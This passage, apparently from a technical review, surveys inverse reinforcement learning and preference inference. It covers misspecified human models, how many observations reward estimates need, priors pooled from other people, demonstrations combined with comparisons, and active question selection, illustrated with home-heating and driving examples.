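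*Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (Ascencio Trejo, Pieters and Alcan, 2026) estimates the person's level of reasoning while the person and robot work together. Before the task, the program computes a policy for each of several levels. During the task, it compares the system's actual movement with the movement each policy predicts, giving more weight to recent errors. It converts the accumulated errors into a probability for each level, then chooses the robot's next action to minimise the expected cost across all levels.

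In simulations, the estimated probabilities moved closer to the ones that generated the simulated person's behaviour. The robot's accumulated cost was lower than when it responded only to the most likely level or averaged its stored responses. But no people took part, and the program cannot recognise behaviour outside its list of policies. It also takes the shared cost as given, so it estimates how far ahead the person reasons, not what they want.

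A machine that has to learn both would need more varied evidence. In the steering example, a correction of 0.5 m could come from a driver who ignores the assistance and has an effort weight of 1, or from one who expects it and has an effort weight of 0.5. If the assistance switched off and the driver knew it, the first driver would still steer 0.5 m, but the second would steer 0.67 m.

### People who are still learning

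New users of a walking aid, or people in their first winter with a heat pump, don't yet know which actions serve them best. Their policy changes as they learn, which violates the assumption that one policy produced the whole record of their behavior. Unlike people learning to exploit a machine's responses, they may still be finding out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies how much an observer can infer about such a person's preferences without seeing the rewards they receive.

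The analysis begins with the weak assumption that the person is a no-regret learner. Regret is the reward the person has lost so far by not following the best policy from the start. A no-regret learner's regret after T steps is at most f(T), where f(T) grows more slowly than T, so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero.

The best action is easy to recover from such a learner. In each situation, the program predicts that whatever the person did there last time is best. It then repeats the person's mistakes one visit late, and adds one blind guess for each situation it has not seen before. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total loss from following these predictions is at most

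|S| + f(T),

where |S| is the number of situations, or states. The average loss per step therefore also falls towards zero.

Behavior may not reveal the size of the rewards. Suppose the occupant of the heated room quickly settles on raising the heat every evening at €1. They may be indifferent, with θ = 0.5, or they may love warmth, with θ = 2. Any single value the controller chooses is wrong by at least 0.75 for one of these two people every evening. Its total error can therefore grow in proportion to T, and no program can avoid this.

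A learner who converges to the Boltzmann choice rule reveals more, because they still choose the worse action some of the time. The program can then infer the rewards from how often they choose each action, as in the earlier heating examples. Suppose a new occupant chooses at random for ten evenings and then behaves as though θ = 1. The controller's estimate of θ rises from about 0.74 after 20 evenings to 0.94 after 100, as the random evenings become a smaller share of the record.

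Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that if the person's errors about their rewards add up to roughly √T, the program's total error grows only slightly faster than √T, so its average error shrinks. This holds only if the program has the value of β and has observed every action at least once. The guarantee also weakens when the person takes some action very rarely, because a small error in estimating a tiny frequency becomes a large error in the inferred reward.

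The paper also conjectures a similar √T limit for a different measure of error, which compares the choice probabilities implied by the estimated and true rewards. It gives one version for tasks with a single situation and another for tasks with many, but proves neither, and no later work appears to have settled them. The paper is entirely theoretical, and real learners may fit neither description. For example, someone who tries the heating schedule twice, finds it confusing and never touches it again has stopped learning long before their regret disappears.

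### How far a small modelling error can move the estimate

No model of a person will be exactly right, so a useful method has to tolerate small errors. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove one discouraging and one encouraging result about how such errors affect the inferred reward. They measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true and assumed choice probabilities, which is zero when the two agree and grows as they differ.

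The discouraging result applies to continuous actions such as steering. For any record and any assumed model, there is a possible person whose choice probabilities are arbitrarily close to the model's but whose true reward function is very far from the one the program infers. The proof constructs this person by changing the probabilities only at the exact actions in the record, which is mathematically possible but unrealistic. For example, a driver with certain preferences might be far more likely to turn the wheel by exactly 3.127 degrees, but no more likely to turn it by 3.126 or 3.128.

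The encouraging result excludes these sudden spikes. It assumes that the logarithm of each action's probability is a strictly curved, single-peaked function of the reward weights, with a curvature of at least c. Then, on average over possible records,

(error in the weights)² ≤ (2/c) × (KL divergence between the true and assumed choices).

The heated room satisfies this assumption if the possible values of θ are limited. If θ lies between 0 and 2, c is about 0.18. Suppose the true value is 1 and the occupant thinks the extra heat costs €1.15 instead of €1. They then raise the heat on 70.1% of evenings instead of 73.1%, a divergence of 0.0023. By the formula, the error in θ is at most about 0.16. With data from unlimited evenings, the controller would infer 0.925, an error of 0.075.

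The limit can be too loose to be useful. If θ could be as high as 5, the curvature would be close to zero at the top of the range, because an occupant who values warmth that much raises the heat nearly every evening whatever the exact value of θ. The same misreading of the price would then give a limit of about 3. The limits that Hong and colleagues derive for false beliefs about how a system responds can also be loose. They contain the factor 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 when γ is 0.9, so they are less informative for people who plan far ahead.

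The result also limits only the error in the weights. A machine that uses them may still perform badly, because some environments magnify a small disagreement about rewards into a large loss, as Hong and colleagues note. A better model of the person lowers the upper limit on the error in the weights, but the actual error can still increase within that limit, as in Milli and Dragan's example.

Hong and colleagues found that the inferred reward usually became more accurate as the assumed model of the person did. They simulated people who underestimated the chance of slipping, were short-sighted in their planning, misjudged a spacecraft's engine power or were still learning to fly it. In each case, a small error in the assumed behaviour went with a small error in the inferred reward.

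They also recorded ten people playing the spacecraft game, in which the aim is to land on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. A program that assumed they were skilled pilots could infer that they were aiming for where they crashed. As the researchers blended more of the players' real behaviour into the assumed model, the estimate of the pad's position steadily improved. But they combined all ten players into one average policy, and the pad's position was the only unknown. An estimate of how a driver trades off speed, comfort and risk could be wrong in more ways.

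### Learning the bias from data

Engineers can list only the biases they have thought of, which is a good reason to learn biases from behaviour instead. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) tried to learn them from demonstrations of many similar tasks, assuming that a person plans the same way in each task while the rewards differ. According to Hong and colleagues, the paper concluded that learning biases is difficult without prior knowledge. Chan and colleagues add that the benefit over the Boltzmann rule was very limited, which the paper attributed to its neural network planning less reliably than an exact method.

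Some prior knowledge is necessary because behaviour alone cannot separate what a person wants from how they plan. In a home, a few direct questions could provide it. If the occupant says on five evenings that they want 21 °C, but turns the dial to 25 °C on four of them, the controller has good evidence that they hold the valve theory. It can then account for this bias when it infers from the dial settings what they want on other evenings.

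When it is impractical to ask people questions, the next best choice may be a model whose errors do little harm. Freedman and colleagues suggest deliberately erring towards less damaging mistakes about the options a person had. Assuming that people are not trying to teach the system is a similar choice, and a proof supports it. No such result shows whether it is safer for a heating controller to assume that an occupant understands the thermostat.

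Learning the bias separately for each person also helps because people with the same false belief may act on it differently. The man who compared the thermostat to a gas pedal told Kempton that turning it up high to get warm quickly felt "sinful", so he sometimes set the temperature he wanted and put up with the cold. On those evenings, a standard correction for the valve theory would give the wrong estimate of the temperature he wanted. Three other people told Kempton that they had repeatedly failed to talk their spouses out of the theory, so in their homes the meaning of a 25 °C setting depends on who chose it.

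## How much behaviour the inference needs

If each person needs a separate model, the data have to come from that person, and people make decisions infrequently. Someone who thinks about the heating once an evening makes thirty decisions a month, however often the controller reads the thermostat. In the single-occupant homes that Kane and Sharma studied, people changed the setting by hand 0.9 times a day, so a hundred changes would take almost four months. The exercise robot that used Observational Repeated IRL had only about ten sessions with each person.

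A sensor log can contain far more readings than decisions. *Statistical Characteristics of Driver Acceleration Behavior and Its Probability Model* (2019) describes a trial in which 32 drivers used instrumented cars for three months, mostly in Shanghai. The cars took ten readings a second for 3,432 hours and collected nearly 124 million data points, or about 3.9 million per driver. At that rate, a driver who follows a truck at the same distance for a minute contributes 600 readings but perhaps only one decision.

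### One weight in the heated room

In the heated room with β = 1, the log-odds of raising the heat are 2θ − 1. Call them x, and suppose the occupant raises the heat on k evenings out of n. The log-probability of the record is

kx − n log(1 + eˣ).

The best estimate of x is at the peak of this curve. The curvature there is n p(1 − p), where p is the raise rate. If the peak is sharp, even a small change in x makes the record much less probable, so the data determine x precisely. The standard error, which measures the typical random error, is one over the square root of the curvature:

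standard error of the log-odds = 1/√(n p(1 − p)).

Suppose the raise rate is 0.731, which corresponds to θ = 1. After ten evenings, the standard error of the log-odds is 1/√(10 × 0.731 × 0.269), or 0.71. Since θ = (x + 1)/2, its standard error is half that, 0.36. A 95% interval for θ extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 0.30 to 1.70.

| Evenings | 95% interval for θ | Prices at which the better action is clear |
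|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.30 to 1.70 | Below €0.60 or above €3.40 |
| 100 | 0.78 to 1.22 | Below €1.56 or above €2.44 |
| 490 | 0.90 to 1.10 | Below €1.80 or above €2.20 |

Ten evenings of data aren't enough to determine whether the controller should heat the room if the price triples to €3. A hundred are enough, but collecting them takes more than three months. Halving the interval takes four times as many evenings, so an accuracy of ten cents would take more than three winters of 150 evenings each.

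The ten-evening interval is only rough, because an occupant with θ = 1 has about a 4% chance of raising the heat on all ten evenings, which would make the estimate grow without limit. Counting each evening's choice as 48 separate five-minute decisions would wrongly narrow the interval to 0.90–1.10.

Near-certain choices reveal little about the strength of a preference, because p(1 − p) shrinks as p approaches 1. If θ is 2, the occupant raises the heat on 95% of evenings, and the controller needs 4.4 times as many evenings for the same precision. If θ is 3, it needs 30 times as many, or about twenty winters to match the hundred-evening interval above. It could infer within days that this occupant wants the heat on at €1, but it would have only a rough estimate of the price at which they would give it up.

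Very inconsistent choices are not much better. With θ = 1 and a hundred evenings, the estimate is accurate to about ±0.40 if β is 0.5 and ±0.15 if β is 2.4. When β is above 2.4, the choices become so predictable that the interval widens again.

### When the preference changes during the wait

The formula assumes that θ stays the same. Suppose instead that it rises by 0.1 a month, perhaps because the occupant now works from home and sits still all day. A controller that uses the last n evenings estimates roughly the average θ over that period, which lags behind the present value by half the change. Treating p(1 − p) as constant for simplicity, the errors are:

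| Evenings used | Standard error | Lag | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.36 |
| 30 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 60 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| 200 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.34 |

The controller does best with about two months of data, which gives a typical error of 0.18. Adding older evenings makes the estimate less accurate, even though it appears more accurate. With 200 evenings, the standard formula gives an accuracy of ±0.16, but the error from lag alone is twice that.

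The drift of 0.1 a month is an invented figure, and research on data requirements tends to assume no drift. *How Much Data is Enough?* (Wang, Liu and Zhao, 2017) examined 46 drivers in Michigan following other cars. For each driver, the researchers added data until more of it hardly changed the distributions of speed, acceleration, gap and relative speed. This took between 150 and 263 minutes of data per driver, with a median of about 225. The Californian highway study that fitted reward functions to individual drivers had about one minute of data for each.

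Wang and colleagues assume that drivers eventually settle into a stable style, so their result can't show whether drivers do. A stable distribution of gaps means that the record contains most of what the driver usually does, but the weights behind the distribution may still be unknown.

### Several weights from the same choices

A reward function for driving might have weights on time, comfort and risk, and the features often rise and fall together. An overtake that saves more time usually needs harder acceleration too. The program can then overstate how much the driver values time and compensate by overstating how much they dislike acceleration, with little effect on the fit. If two features have a correlation of r across the options the driver chose among, the number of decisions needed for a given precision is multiplied by

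1/(1 − r²).

That is about 5 for a correlation of 0.9 and 50 for 0.99. The compensating errors may be harmless in the old car, but they will cause wrong predictions in a new one that accelerates more smoothly.

The heated room has the same difficulty if the controller must also estimate the weight on cost, which the calculations above fixed at 1. If two degrees always cost €1, the two features are perfectly correlated, and the controller can't separate their weights however many evenings it observes. Suppose the price is 90 cents on half of a hundred evenings and €1.10 on the other half. The 95% interval for the weight on cost then runs from −3.4 to 5.4, so the controller can't tell whether the occupant dislikes paying. With prices of 50 cents and €1.50, the interval from a hundred evenings narrows to between 0.08 and 1.92 because the prices differ more.

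A feature that is the same for every option, such as fresh air in a room whose windows always stay shut, never affects the choice, so any estimate of its weight must come from the prior or from a penalty in the optimisation program.

### Situations the record leaves out

The situations that matter most for safety are often the rarest. Wang and colleagues cite a US rate of 77 injuries per 100 million miles in 2013, or one every 1.3 million miles. At 13,000 miles a year, one person would take a century to drive that far. Across 26 papers they reviewed, accident research used about three years of data on average, while models of ordinary driving used 288 minutes. A single driver rarely meets even common hazards. If it snows on one trip in 200, someone who makes two trips a day would take nearly three years to drive in snow ten times.

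People avoid situations they dislike, so those situations are missing from the record of their behaviour. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan and colleagues, 2026) points out that one person's behaviour usually covers a narrow part of the possible states, which weakens the inference. Someone who chooses more randomly reaches more situations than someone who chooses consistently, but each choice is weaker evidence of what they want.

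A change in the physical system can put people in situations missing from the recorded behaviour. In an example from Tran and colleagues, a train line closes and commuters have to choose among routes they may never have taken. If someone has never used a crowded bus, a record of their train journeys may be of little use for inferring how much they mind crowds.

A reward function with a few weights produces a value for any situation. If it was fitted on dry roads, it will apply the same trade-off between gap and delay on ice, because its formula has no separate term for ice. That trade-off may be right, but it follows from the engineer's choice of features, and no recorded behaviour supports it.

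The feasible set of Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues is certain to shrink only if enough of the added behaviour is new. The limit on the person's mistakes must be smaller than the fraction of the added behaviour that falls outside the combinations of situation and action already in the record, divided by the number of those combinations. If the record contains 20 combinations and 10% of the added behaviour is outside them, the limit must be below 0.005, on a scale where the rewards of all combinations add up to 1. Weaker evidence may still help, but the set is not guaranteed to shrink.

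### What the theory guarantees

For rewards with a few weights, the best results resemble the standard-error formula. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of recorded trajectories. They measure the error in units that take account of curvature. In the heated room, where each evening contributes a curvature of 4p(1 − p) = 0.786, the leading term is

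0.786 × (error in θ)² ≈ 1/n.

For a hundred evenings, this gives an error of 0.113, the same as the standard error calculated earlier. Classical statistics predicts this for very large samples. The new theorem gives a bound of the same form for finite samples, apart from constants and logarithmic terms.

The paper calls this a fast rate because earlier bounds for IRL shrank only as 1/√n. Those bounds limited how much worse the fitted model could be than the best possible one. Reducing the bound to a tenth used to take a hundred times as many trajectories and now takes ten times as many. The error in θ itself still halves only when the data quadruple.

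The theorem has several conditions:

- The reward is a weighted sum of known, bounded features.
- The trajectories are independent of one another.
- Every possible change in the weights would change the person's behaviour.
- The number of trajectories exceeds a minimum, which rises as the weakest curvature falls.

The third condition rules out ambiguities that no amount of data can remove. If no set of weights describes the person correctly, the theorem still applies, but the estimate converges to the weights that fit the behaviour best, which may not represent what the person wants.

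The length of the task, called the horizon, mainly affects the minimum, which can grow with the square of the number of steps when outcomes depend on chance. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) has a similar threshold that grows with the fourth power, so a task twice as long might need about sixteen times as much information before the paper's guarantee applies. Villin and colleagues consider the threshold conservative, and their method worked in experiments with much less information.

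Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove a lower bound on the error that no method can beat. Without chance events, the total squared error can't shrink faster than in proportion to d/n, where d is the number of weights and n is the number of trajectories. Learning ten weights therefore takes about ten times as many trajectories as learning one weight with the same total error.

If the reward can be any smooth function of the state, the cost is much higher. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the squared error then shrinks roughly as

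n^(−2m/(2m + k)),

where k is the number of quantities that describe the state and m measures how smooth the function is. With m = 2, halving the error takes about 6 times as much data for a state described by one number, 16 times for the four numbers that describe one car and 64 times for the eight that describe two. Their lower bound has the same exponent, so a cleverer algorithm can't avoid this growth unless it assumes more about the reward.

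Their upper bound also divides n by the mixing time, which is roughly how long the system's earlier state continues to affect its current one. If that is a minute for traffic, an hour of readings at ten per second counts as about 60 observations, not 36,000.

Other lower bounds depend on the number of states instead of the number of weights. *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2021) constructs many decision problems that produce similar trajectories but require different rewards. A program with too few trajectories can't identify which problem produced them. The number needed grows at least as fast as N log N for N states, so going from 10 states to 1,000 multiplies this lower bound by about 300. The bound applies when the program must also learn how the system responds.

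Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied the harder task of finding every reward function that fits. In the worst case, the number of samples needed grows with the cube of the horizon and the inverse square of the permitted error. Even this result assumes that the program can query what the person would do in any state. A heating controller that learns from ordinary use can't query what the occupant would do if the room were at 12 °C.

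Guarantees of this kind can greatly overstate what a typical task needs. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, calculated that two older guarantees would require between 64,963 and 3.65 million demonstrations in small simulated grids, depending on the guarantee and the permitted loss. In a grid of 25 squares with four features, their own Bayesian estimate of the possible loss came close to zero after five or six demonstrations. However, the simulated teacher in that grid always acted optimally, which an occupant does not.

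### One demonstration and fourteen comparisons

Some methods described as needing few observations reduce computation but not human effort. "Few trajectories" can refer to the person's recorded behaviour or to the alternatives that the program computes.

Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti (2025), in *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations*, mainly reduce the number of alternatives. Their program starts with small weights and computes the best trajectory for them. It then searches for a change in the weights that would make the demonstration more probable, giving more influence to alternatives that are already plausible. It computes the best trajectory for the new weights and accepts the change only if this trajectory is closer to the demonstration in features or cost. Otherwise, it tries a quarter of the change.

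In a simulation, a robot arm had to reach a target among four boxes. The program needed 14 computed trajectories and finished in 22 seconds. One earlier method needed 20 trajectories and took 100 seconds, and another needed 55 and took 51 seconds. All three methods used the same single demonstration. A solver generated it from a known cost function, so it contained no human hesitation, mistakes or changes of mind.

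That one demonstration had to determine 37 weights. On the original task, the learned weights produced a movement that cost about 14% more than the best possible one under the true cost function. When the researchers moved the boxes and the target, the cost was twice the best possible. However, the supposedly best movement hit the boxes and the learned one did not, so the robot may have behaved more sensibly with the learned weights, even though they did not accurately reproduce the original preferences.

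A fast method of this kind would help a car update its estimate while driving. In the heated room, the inference would still need the hundred evenings of observation, because comparing the only two options, raising the heat and leaving it alone, already takes almost no computation.

### Rewards that fit the record too well

A reward function overfits when it represents accidents in the record as preferences. Suppose the original five evenings ran from Monday to Friday, and the occupant left the heat alone on Friday. If the engineer adds a feature for Fridays, the program can fit the record perfectly by making θ very large and giving heating on Fridays an even larger penalty. The occupant then seems to value warmth above almost everything else except on Fridays, though they may just have come home late that Friday.

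Very large weights are a common sign of overfitting. One method that Mehrdad and colleagues used for comparison kept increasing its weights well beyond what the task needed. In a test with a point moving among four obstacles, it put so much weight on avoiding the obstacles that the point never reached the target when it started behind them.

The usual check is to fit the weights to some of the behaviour and see how well they predict the rest. This would expose the Friday rule as soon as the occupant raised the heat on a Friday. It works less well for moderate errors. If the controller uses 20 held-back evenings to compare the true value, θ = 1, with 1.3, the wrong value predicts those evenings better about one time in three.

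Held-out evenings also can't reveal an error that affects predictions only under conditions missing from the record. At a price of €1, an occupant with a weight of 1 on warmth and 1 on cost raises the heat on 73% of evenings, and so does one with a weight of 0.5 on warmth and 0 on cost. Held-out evenings at €1 can't distinguish between the two, however many there are. At €3, the first occupant raises the heat on 27% of evenings and the second still on 73%.

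Checking whether the robot's policy has stopped changing is an even weaker test. Trinh and colleagues tried a rule that stopped asking for demonstrations once several in a row had left the policy unchanged. It was significantly worse than their own method at detecting when the robot had learned enough. A policy can stay the same because the last few demonstrations were alike.

Their method draws many reward functions from the posterior and calculates how much the robot's policy would lose under each. It stops when there is high confidence that at least 95% of the losses are below a chosen limit. When 11 people taught simulated robots, it stopped after they had demonstrated actions in 22% to 25% of the states, compared with 45% to 69% for the stability rule and a held-out check. People rated its results slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. The method assumes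 the posterior is correct, so a wrong model of the person could make it stop too soon.

A stricter held-out test uses a whole block of unusual behaviour, such as the last month or every evening at the highest price, instead of evenings picked at random. It can reveal drift and a wrong weight on cost, which a random selection tends to hide. But it leaves fewer evenings for fitting, and the record must already contain the kind of change the engineer is worried about.

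## Learning preferences from fewer observations

A heating controller that needs a hundred evenings to estimate θ will have an unreliable estimate for most of its first winter. It can need fewer evenings if it also uses other information, such as records from other homes or answers to a few questions. This information has drawbacks too, and some of it can bias the estimate away from what the occupant wants.

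### Borrowing from other people

Suppose a heating company has estimated θ in many homes and found an average of 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.3. A new controller can use this distribution as its prior. The prior and the evenings then count in proportion to their precision, which is one over the square of the standard error. The prior has a precision of 1/0.3², or 11.1. Each evening adds about 0.79 if θ is near 1, so ten evenings add 7.9. If those evenings point to θ = 1.0, the combined estimate is

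(11.1 × 0.8 + 7.9 × 1.0) / (11.1 + 7.9) = 0.88,

with a standard error of 1/√19, or 0.23. Reaching the same standard error without the prior would take 24 evenings, so the records from other homes are worth two weeks of observation.

They can do harm if the occupant is unusual. Someone with θ = 2 raises the heat on 95% of evenings, and because these choices are so predictable, each adds a precision of only 0.18. Ten evenings that point to 2.0 move the estimate only to 0.97. The formula treats the evidence as a bell curve, which is a poor approximation here, and an exact calculation gives about 1.1. If the price triples to €3, the controller will leave the room at 19 °C, although the extra heat is worth €1 more to this occupant than it costs. Heating becomes worthwhile at that price when θ is above 1.5, and the estimate would take about 54 evenings to pass that value.

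A prior that allows for different types of people adapts faster. Suppose 5% of occupants belong to a warmth-loving group with an average θ of 2.0 and the same spread. If a new occupant raises the heat on each of the first ten evenings, the probability that they belong to this group rises from 5% to about 46%. The cruise control that gave a fourth driver another driver's reward function used a cruder version of this idea.

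Pooling also passes on mistakes. If the company counted evenings when people were out as choices to leave the heat alone, its average of 0.8 is too low, and its estimate for every new customer starts with that error. People may also mean different things by the same input. In *Data sparse inference of operator spatial reward models in uncertain environments*, Ray, Pandey and Ahmed (2026) describe a planning tool for rescue drones that accepts instructions such as "near the lake". They expect the tool to improve more by learning from each user than from a broad group of experts, because users may disagree about what counts as near.

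Few-shot learning applies the same reasoning across tasks. A program first learns from many people how their preferences in one task relate to those in another, and then needs only a few examples of the new task. Suppose that θ in people's bedrooms typically differs from θ in their living rooms by 0.2. A hundred evenings in the living room give an estimate with a standard error of 0.11. As a starting estimate for the bedroom, it has a standard error of √(0.11² + 0.2²), or 0.23, which is again about as precise as an estimate from 24 evenings in the bedroom. The program has to learn the figure of 0.2 from other homes, and the method helps little if the two tasks are hardly related.

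Where no suitable records exist, an engineer can ask a language model for a prior, for example by describing a retired couple in a draughty house and requesting a plausible range for θ. Suppose the model gives 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Ten evenings of data pointing to 1.0 would lower the estimate only to 1.46. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the same evenings would lower it to 1.17. The stated confidence therefore matters as much as the guess, and the engineer should test that confidence on homes with long records before relying on it. Ray and colleagues are similarly cautious about giving a generative model all the details of a rescue and letting it write the plan, since a competent operator would still have to review the result.

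### A demonstration first, then questions

People can also give demonstrations or compare options, which provides evidence that ordinary use doesn't. People may perform a demonstration badly, though it contains many choices. Comparing two options is easier, but each answer provides at most one bit of information, enough to halve a set of equally likely reward functions. Ten perfect answers could identify one function out of 1,024. Real answers provide less information, and Zhou and Biyik (2026) note in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* that asking someone thousands of such questions is often impractical.

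*Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2021) combines demonstrations with comparisons. The program turns one or more demonstrations into a posterior over the reward weights, then asks the person for comparisons chosen to narrow it. In three simulated tasks, one demonstration and ten comparisons gave weights as accurate as those learned from comparisons alone after 30 comparisons for driving, 35 for landing a spacecraft and 20 for moving a robot arm.

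Adding demonstrations beyond the first helped less reliably. Three demonstrations worked better than one for the spacecraft, but for driving they did so only in the early stages. For the robot arm, where good demonstrations are hard to produce, three worked worse than one because the poor ones concentrated the posterior around the wrong weights.

Bıyık and colleagues also prove that collecting demonstrations first provides at least as much information as any other order. A demonstration is equally informative whenever it comes, but a program that already has it can choose better questions. In their simulations, the advantage was consistent but small.

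They then asked 15 people to teach a real robot arm to reach a target while keeping low and avoiding a block. Each person taught it in two ways, once with five demonstrations and Bayesian IRL, and once with a single demonstration and 15 comparisons. People thought the robot did the task better when taught with comparisons, and they preferred teaching it that way. With Bayesian IRL, the robot often learned to put too much weight on avoiding the block. When the block stood closer to the arm than in training, it sometimes didn't try to reach the target.

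This was a hard test for demonstrations because many participants struggled to steer the arm from a keyboard, which is much harder than turning a thermostat. Participants also did not rate the mixed method as easier overall. The program took about 45 seconds to generate each question, or about 11 minutes over 15 questions, and several participants complained about the delay.

Comparisons have a further use in driving because engineers control the options and can leave out any that break traffic rules. In Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues (2023), *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles*, eight people compared simulated drives past a stop sign and towards a pedestrian crossing. Every drive obeyed the traffic rules, even though some drivers like to roll through stop signs.

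A program can also fit all the evidence together instead of in stages. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, point out that a neural network trained on demonstrations and then on comparisons may forget what only the demonstrations contained. Their method treats both as rankings. Good demonstrations rank above whatever the machine currently does, and bad demonstrations rank below it. For each item in a ranking, the program assumes that the person chose it over everything ranked lower:

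P(item i) = exp(βR(i)) / (exp(βR(i)) + the sum of exp(βR(j)) over every lower item j).

With limited feedback, this approach did better than training in stages, and combining types of feedback often helped. But Brown and colleagues generated all the feedback by computer from the true reward functions, so they did not test how people's mistakes would affect the rankings.

A physical correction falls between a demonstration and a comparison. If an occupant overrides the machine's choice on a thermostat with nine settings, the new setting can provide up to 3.2 bits of information, compared with one bit for saying "too warm". It provides less if the occupant acted in haste.

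### Learning from a partner's own work

All these methods interrupt people or give them extra work. The pizza-making study by Candon and colleagues tried to avoid this by learning about the robot's job from the way people did their own. The robot passed ingredients and the person assembled the pizza. A person might want the cheese on before the sauce, for example, or no more than two ingredients on the table at once. The program assumed that the same weights w applied to both partners:

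preference reward = w · (features of the robot's action + features of the person's action).

If the person always adds cheese first, the program increases the weight on that order, and the robot should then fetch the cheese first. The person can also change these weights by pressing a button to approve or reject the robot's action.

Candon and colleagues tested this in 100 simulated collaborations of ten pizzas each, and with 21 people who made three pizzas each. The error is the distance between the estimated and true weights. For the last column, they simulated a robot using the weights learned from each person, then counted how many of its actions went against that person's preferences.

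| Evidence used | Error, simulated people | Error, real people | Conflicting robot actions, real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button presses | 0.25 | 1.01 | 47% |
| The person's own actions | 0.24 | 0.91 | 33% |
| Both | 0.15 | 0.85 | 36% |

With real people, the differences in error were not statistically significant (p = 0.07), and learning from their actions alone led to the fewest conflicts, so it is uncertain whether the button presses helped the robot at all. The simulated people had judged every robot action correctly. Real people give feedback less regularly, and the robot had to remind them.

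To combine the two sources, the program needs a rationality parameter for each. In the heated room with β = 1, one evening of raising the heat multiplies the odds of θ = 1 against θ = 0 by e. Suppose the occupant can also press a button to approve or reject heating at €1, and the engineer assumes β = 10 for the button. One press then multiplies or divides the odds by e¹⁰, so one mistaken press can cancel ten evenings of evidence. Candon and colleagues found in simulation that wrong assumptions about β made the estimates worse. In their study with people, they fitted both values to each person's practice pizza.

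The shared weights are a strong assumption outside the kitchen. For example, if a driver wants the car to drive more gently than they do, the program will learn the wrong preference even from accurate observations.

### Choosing the most informative question

Questions help more if the program chooses them well. The usual measure is expected information gain:

information gain = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty about the answer once θ is known.

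Both terms are entropies, measured in bits. The first is large when the program can't predict the answer. The second is large when the person could easily answer either way, whatever their preferences. A good question makes the first term large and keeps the second small.

Suppose the controller considers θ = 1 and θ = 2 equally likely and needs to know whether to heat at €3. On an evening at €1, the occupant raises the heat with probability 0.73 if θ = 1 and 0.95 if θ = 2, so their choice provides only 0.07 bits of information about θ on average. At €3, the probabilities are 0.27 and 0.73, and the choice provides 0.16 bits. One evening at €3 thus provides more information than two at €1. The controller can't set energy prices, but it can watch more closely on expensive evenings or ask what the occupant would do at €3.

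An older rule, volume removal, selects questions whose answers are equally likely. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a question with two identical options is among the best possible under this rule, even though its answer reveals nothing. Nearly identical options also waste people's time, such as whether a car should merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour. Information gain avoids such questions because its second term cancels the first. In tests with 15 people in simulations and 12 with a real robot, participants found the questions chosen by information gain significantly easier.

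The same measure can determine when to stop asking questions. Bıyık and colleagues give each question a cost and prove that the program should stop when no question's expected information exceeds its cost. In the example above, the best question is expected to provide 0.16 bits at even odds, about 0.06 when one value of θ has reached a probability of 90%, and 0.03 at 95%. If each question has a cost of 0.05 bits, the program stops when that probability is between 90% and 95%. The theorem doesn't set the costs, so the engineer has to decide how many bits a minute of someone's time is worth.

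Calculating information gain requires many samples from the posterior, which is slow if the reward function is a large neural network. Zhou and Biyik restrict the samples to a few directions in which the network's parameters can vary, and update the posterior after each answer. On simulated control benchmarks, their method needed the same number of comparisons as the alternatives or fewer, and ran much faster.

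### Demonstrations on request

In active IRL, a program chooses demonstrations in the same way, by asking the person to start from a particular situation. For example, it might ask a driver to spend a few minutes on an icy road in a simulator, because the driver's own record may not contain one.

*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between learning the reward function and learning only to act well. For the second aim, it uses the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) standard, which the machine meets when the probability is at least 1 − δ that its policy loses less than ε compared with the best one.

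Their method, PAC-EIG, chooses each demonstration in four steps:

1. Draw many possible sets of action values from the posterior.
2. For each set, compare the machine's planned action in every situation with the alternatives, and label it correct, nearly correct or wrong.
3. Simulate what the person would do from each possible starting point, and calculate how much this would reveal about the labels.
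4. Ask for a demonstration from the most revealing starting point.

One earlier method made the same mistake as volume removal, treating unpredictable behaviour as informative. It looked for starting points where the person's actions were hardest to predict. Bajgar and colleagues built a small grid with a "jail" from which nobody could escape. All actions there were equally useless, so a person would choose among them at random. The earlier method asked for demonstrations from the jail every time and learned nothing, while their own method led to the best policy within ten demonstrations in all 16 trials.

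They also prove that PAC-EIG eventually meets the standard even when people make mistakes. Until it does, at least one situation remains where a demonstration would provide a minimum amount of information. The initial uncertainty is finite, so these gains can't continue forever. For |S| situations and |A| actions, the expected number of demonstrations is at most

4h|A|²(|A| − 1)³|S| / (δ(1 − e^(−β(1−γ)ε))²),

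where h is the initial uncertainty about the labels, at most log(3)|S||A|(|A| − 1).

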